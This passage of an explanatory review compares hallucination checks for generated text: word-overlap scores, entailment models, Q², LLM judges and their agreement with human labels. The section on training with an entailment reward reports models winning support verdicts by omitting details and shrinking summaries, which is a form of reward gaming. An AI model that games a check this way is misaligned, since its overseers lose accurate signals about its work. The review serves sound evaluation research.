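| BLEU-4 | 0.493 | 0.773 | 0.846 | 0.665 |
| Single-word F1 | 0.462 | 0.511 | 0.864 | 0.638 |

The direct checks were clearly better on average. If the scores of supported and unsupported texts followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught half of the unsupported texts would wrongly flag about 10 percent of the supported ones with the entailment model and 24 percent with ROUGE-L. On the BBC summaries, all three overlap scores did slightly worse than guessing.

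BEGIN is the exception. Its supported replies had an average ROUGE-L of 0.47 with the source, compared with 0.16 for its unsupported replies, a much larger gap than in any other collection. When a model either copies the source or invents content, measuring word overlap can work as well as an 11-billion-parameter entailment model.

All three direct checks did worse when the source was longer than 200 tokens, though the entailment model and Q² still had an AUROC above 0.825 on sources of more than 500 tokens. They also missed subtle errors. One source explains that "philately" is the English version of a French word, and all three accepted a reply that called it a French word. Averaging scores over sentences or questions can hide such errors, as averaging does with perplexity. *TRUE* suggests using the lowest score instead, though this rejects more supported texts.

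Some of the checks' apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. The researchers inspected 80 texts on which all three checks disagreed with the human label, and found that the label was wrong for 35 of them. Among 100 texts chosen at random, only 10 had a wrong label.

### Do the checks agree with people on different material?

Kulkarni and colleagues tested six groups of metrics on four datasets, with 37 language models from five families. Only two of the datasets, BEGIN and HaluEval, came with human labels for existing responses, so the comparison with human labels does not involve the 37 models. It also leaves out BLEU and ROUGE.

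The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but its appendix lists the smaller GPT-4o mini. The judge chose among five descriptions of each BEGIN reply. Two of these counted as hallucinations, one for replies that add information to the source and one for replies that contradict the source or the conversation.

The paper's main table gives average scores of 0.74 for the judge, 0.72 for a combination of five metrics, 0.68 for Q², 0.67 for Critic (an entailment classifier trained on dialogue), 0.65 for Knowledge-BERTScore (similarity of meaning to the source) and 0.50 for UniEval's consistency score. These are not strictly comparable, because the table uses one measure for the judge and Critic and another for the rest. The appendix gives all of them as weighted F1, which averages the F1 for hallucinations and the F1 for correct responses according to how common each is:

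| Method | BEGIN, films | BEGIN, general topics | BEGIN, Wikipedia | HaluEval, dialogue | HaluEval, questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Combination | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Knowledge-BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Q² | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
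| UniEval consistency | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Flagging everything (calculated) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The paper doesn't include the last row, which follows from the share of hallucinations in each collection. UniEval and Knowledge-BERTScore match that row on BEGIN because they flagged nearly every reply, and the combination did the same on two of the three BEGIN collections.

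The judge was the only method with reasonable scores everywhere, but it was far from reliable. Of the general-topic replies, about 82 percent were hallucinations but the judge flagged only 52 percent, so it must have missed more than a third of the hallucinations.

The metrics also agreed little with one another, and UniEval's score on BEGIN had a moderate negative correlation with the judge's verdicts. A likely reason, given in *Mycelium*, is that methods called "hallucination detection" are often built and tested for quite different problems.

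On the other two datasets, the 37 models wrote new responses. Models from the Gemma family often declined to answer, which lowered their Knowledge-BERTScore but raised their scores from Critic and the judge. An explanation such as "The file does not give a reason" needs a metric that scores such answers highly, as Critic and the judge did.

### Newer judges

Alansari and Luqman still describe human annotation as the gold standard, so researchers test new judges against human labels. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one annotator checked 101 claims from AI search answers and found 46 unsupported. Gemini-3 Flash caught all 46 and GPT-5.2 caught 45, and each wrongly flagged three to five of the 55 supported claims.

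This is much better than the 2022 checks, but the sample was balanced between claims that Gemini had accepted and claims it had rejected. Only about 50 were accepted claims, so even though none of them were errors, the true error rate among accepted claims could be as high as 6 percent. If most of a system's claims are supported, that 6 percent could be a large share of all its hallucinations.

High agreement can also be misleading. *EJAI* (2026) checked 185 claims from a system that uses retrieved documents to discuss data centres and environmental justice. Each claim had two human labels.

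| Rater | Claims flagged as unsupported | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 85.1% |
| People | 9.5% | 88.6% (with each other) |

Raw agreement with human labels can't show whether GPT-4o or the much newer GPT-6 Astra is better at finding hallucinations. People labelled only 9.5 percent of the claims unsupported, so a judge that accepted every claim would agree with 90.5 percent of their labels. GPT-4o appears to match the human labels better, but *EJAI* reports both judges' results and treats neither as definitive.

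A judge's accuracy also depends on the examples used to write its prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) refined a prompt by running it with DeepSeek on 540 hand-labelled texts. DeepSeek's chance-corrected agreement with people fell from 0.56 on those texts to 0.35 on 108 new ones. For Kimi, another language model, it was 0.71 on both sets. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with people on both sets but cost too much to use on all the texts.

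### Long documents and chains of reasoning

A language-model judge can do well on a long document if it examines one claim at a time. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) had a judge check each cited claim in long Chinese legal research reports against its source. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with a legal expert was 0.82.

But small error rates add up over a long explanation. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), one annotator judged whether source documents supported 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29 percent. If a judge had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging each supported sentence, an explanation with ten supported sentences would have a 65 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

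A model can reach a correct conclusion through an unsupported step, so *SAFE* (2026) checks each step against the evidence while the model is still reasoning, before an error can affect later steps. Many step checkers come from mathematics, where a step can be valid without a supporting document, so they don't necessarily test whether a source supports each step.

*C2-Faith* (2026) tests judges by inserting faulty steps into some chains of reasoning and deleting steps from others, so researchers know exactly what a judge should find. But a judge that sees only a model's stated reasoning cannot tell whether the model reached its answer that way. *C2-Faith* cites research in which a biased input changed a model's answer but not its stated reasoning.

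LLM judges may also favour their own output, hallucinate themselves, cost a lot and give results that are hard to reproduce, according to *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026). The paper reports that these problems have renewed interest in smaller entailment-style classifiers.

### Do trained checkers just reward copying?

A checker that compares meanings in principle may still rely on shared words in practice. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus and colleagues tested this with human ratings of 16 summarisers on CNN and Daily Mail articles. They examined two trained entailment checkers, FactCC and DAE. (Ladhak and colleagues tested a training method based on the second.)

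FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with human ratings of support but at 0.59 with density, the measure of copying. DAE's scores correlated at 0.38 with the human ratings and 0.76 with density. Some correlation with copying is legitimate, because copied text is usually supported. But the human ratings correlated with density only about as strongly as they did with DAE, so DAE's correlation with density was roughly twice that of the human ratings.

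Durmus and colleagues then measured how often each score correctly identified which of two summarisers produced better supported summaries. They tested all pairs, then only pairs of summarisers that copied relatively little and had human ratings above 4.5 out of 5.

| Score | All pairs | Pairs of well-supported, less extractive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
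| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Checker trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Over all pairs, the trained checkers did no better than density, which needs no training. Among the better systems, which differ less in density, every existing score did worse than chance.

The last row shows Durmus and colleagues' remedy. They trained a checker alongside a second component that learned to predict density from the checker's internal representation. Whenever the second component succeeded, training changed the representation to make density harder to predict. The resulting checker did better on both sets of pairs, so dependence on copying is at least partly avoidable.

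Metrics for the quality of chatbot replies had a similar problem with perplexity and length. On conversations between people with assigned personas, the USL-H metric correlated about as strongly with reply length (0.51) as with human ratings (0.50). On another dataset, a simple combination of perplexity and length predicted the human ratings better than any of the trained metrics.

These checkers are small by current standards, so the results may not apply to a modern LLM judge. The same test would show whether they do, by comparing the judge's assessments with people's on explanations that copy about equally from their sources.

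### Training on an entailment check

These checks could show further faults when used as targets. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue that scoring text without a reference means grading one text generator with another. Such a metric favours output from models similar to the one it uses, and can give lower scores to better texts, including those written by humans. A program can also search for the output that scores highest. They recommend using these metrics to diagnose a model's behaviour, not to measure progress.

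Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, tried an entailment model as a reward. They started with a summariser trained in the usual way on BBC articles. For a whole summary y of article x, the reward was in effect:

$$r = (1-\alpha)\ln P(x \text{ entails } y) + \alpha \ln\frac{P_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{now}}(y \mid x)}$$

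The first term rewards summaries that the source text supports. The second penalises summaries to which the current model assigns a much higher probability than the starting model did, which keeps the writing from drifting too far from the starting model's. The table compares the starting model with two trained versions, which also differed in how randomly they picked words. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per model.

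| Measure | Starting model | Weak restraint (α = 0.1) | Stronger restraint (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the entailment model | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Contains the important information | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 37.6 | 34.8 | 37.3 |
| Average length | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
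| Coverage | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

With weak restraint, people judged twice the share of summaries to be supported, and nearly all the summaries remained easy to understand. ROUGE-L fell, so a developer who relied on ROUGE-L would have rejected the best of the three models. The fall is unsurprising because ROUGE-L measures overlap with the human reference summaries, and people judged only 23.6 percent of those to be supported.

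The summaries became 18 percent shorter and somewhat more extractive, but copying probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. Among the smaller models in the study, FactPegasus, which uses a different training method, copied more than the entailment-trained model (coverage of 78.3 against 76.1 percent). Yet only 62.0 percent of its summaries passed the entailment check, compared with 79.9 percent for the entailment-trained model.

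A model can get a better support verdict by leaving details out. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict had changed during training, in most cases from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the grounds for an arrest. Such omissions make a summary safer, but they can defeat the purpose of an explanation. "The loan was refused" would get nearly the highest possible support reward, although it gives no reason.

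The reward also missed some errors, so training with it couldn't remove them. The entailment model accepted 94.7 percent of the summaries, but people accepted only 56.6 percent. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a job title that wasn't in the article. Roit and colleagues suspect that the entailment model sometimes relied on information from its own training instead of the article.

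### Jobs for the cheap scores

Word overlap and simple counts remain useful for the properties they measure directly. For example, coverage rose by six points in the entailment-trained summariser, which the support scores alone would not have revealed. Density is also a useful baseline for new checkers. If a checker can't beat density at ranking systems, as FactCC and DAE couldn't, the comparison gives no evidence that it measures more than copying.

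Measuring output length can help detect a collapse that a support score misses. When Roit and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter model, a larger share of its summaries passed the entailment check, but the summaries shrank to half the length of the references. Summaries from the larger models changed length only slightly. For explanations, a sudden drop in average length would be a reason to check whether the model has stopped giving reasons.

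Perplexity can help find broken or badly written output, though the evidence is indirect. In the chatbot study, perplexity alone predicted human ratings of everyday conversations about as well as USL-H did.

A change in ROUGE can show that a new version of a model writes differently from the old one, but the outputs must be checked against their sources to learn whether support has changed too. On summaries of Reddit posts, Roit and colleagues compared their starting model with a model that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on human preferences. The starting model had a ROUGE-L score of 29.1 and an average summary length of 27.7, while the preference-trained model had a score of 25.5 and an average length of 37.1. The lower score correctly reflected a change in style, but the entailment model classified about 94 percent of the summaries from each model as supported by the posts.
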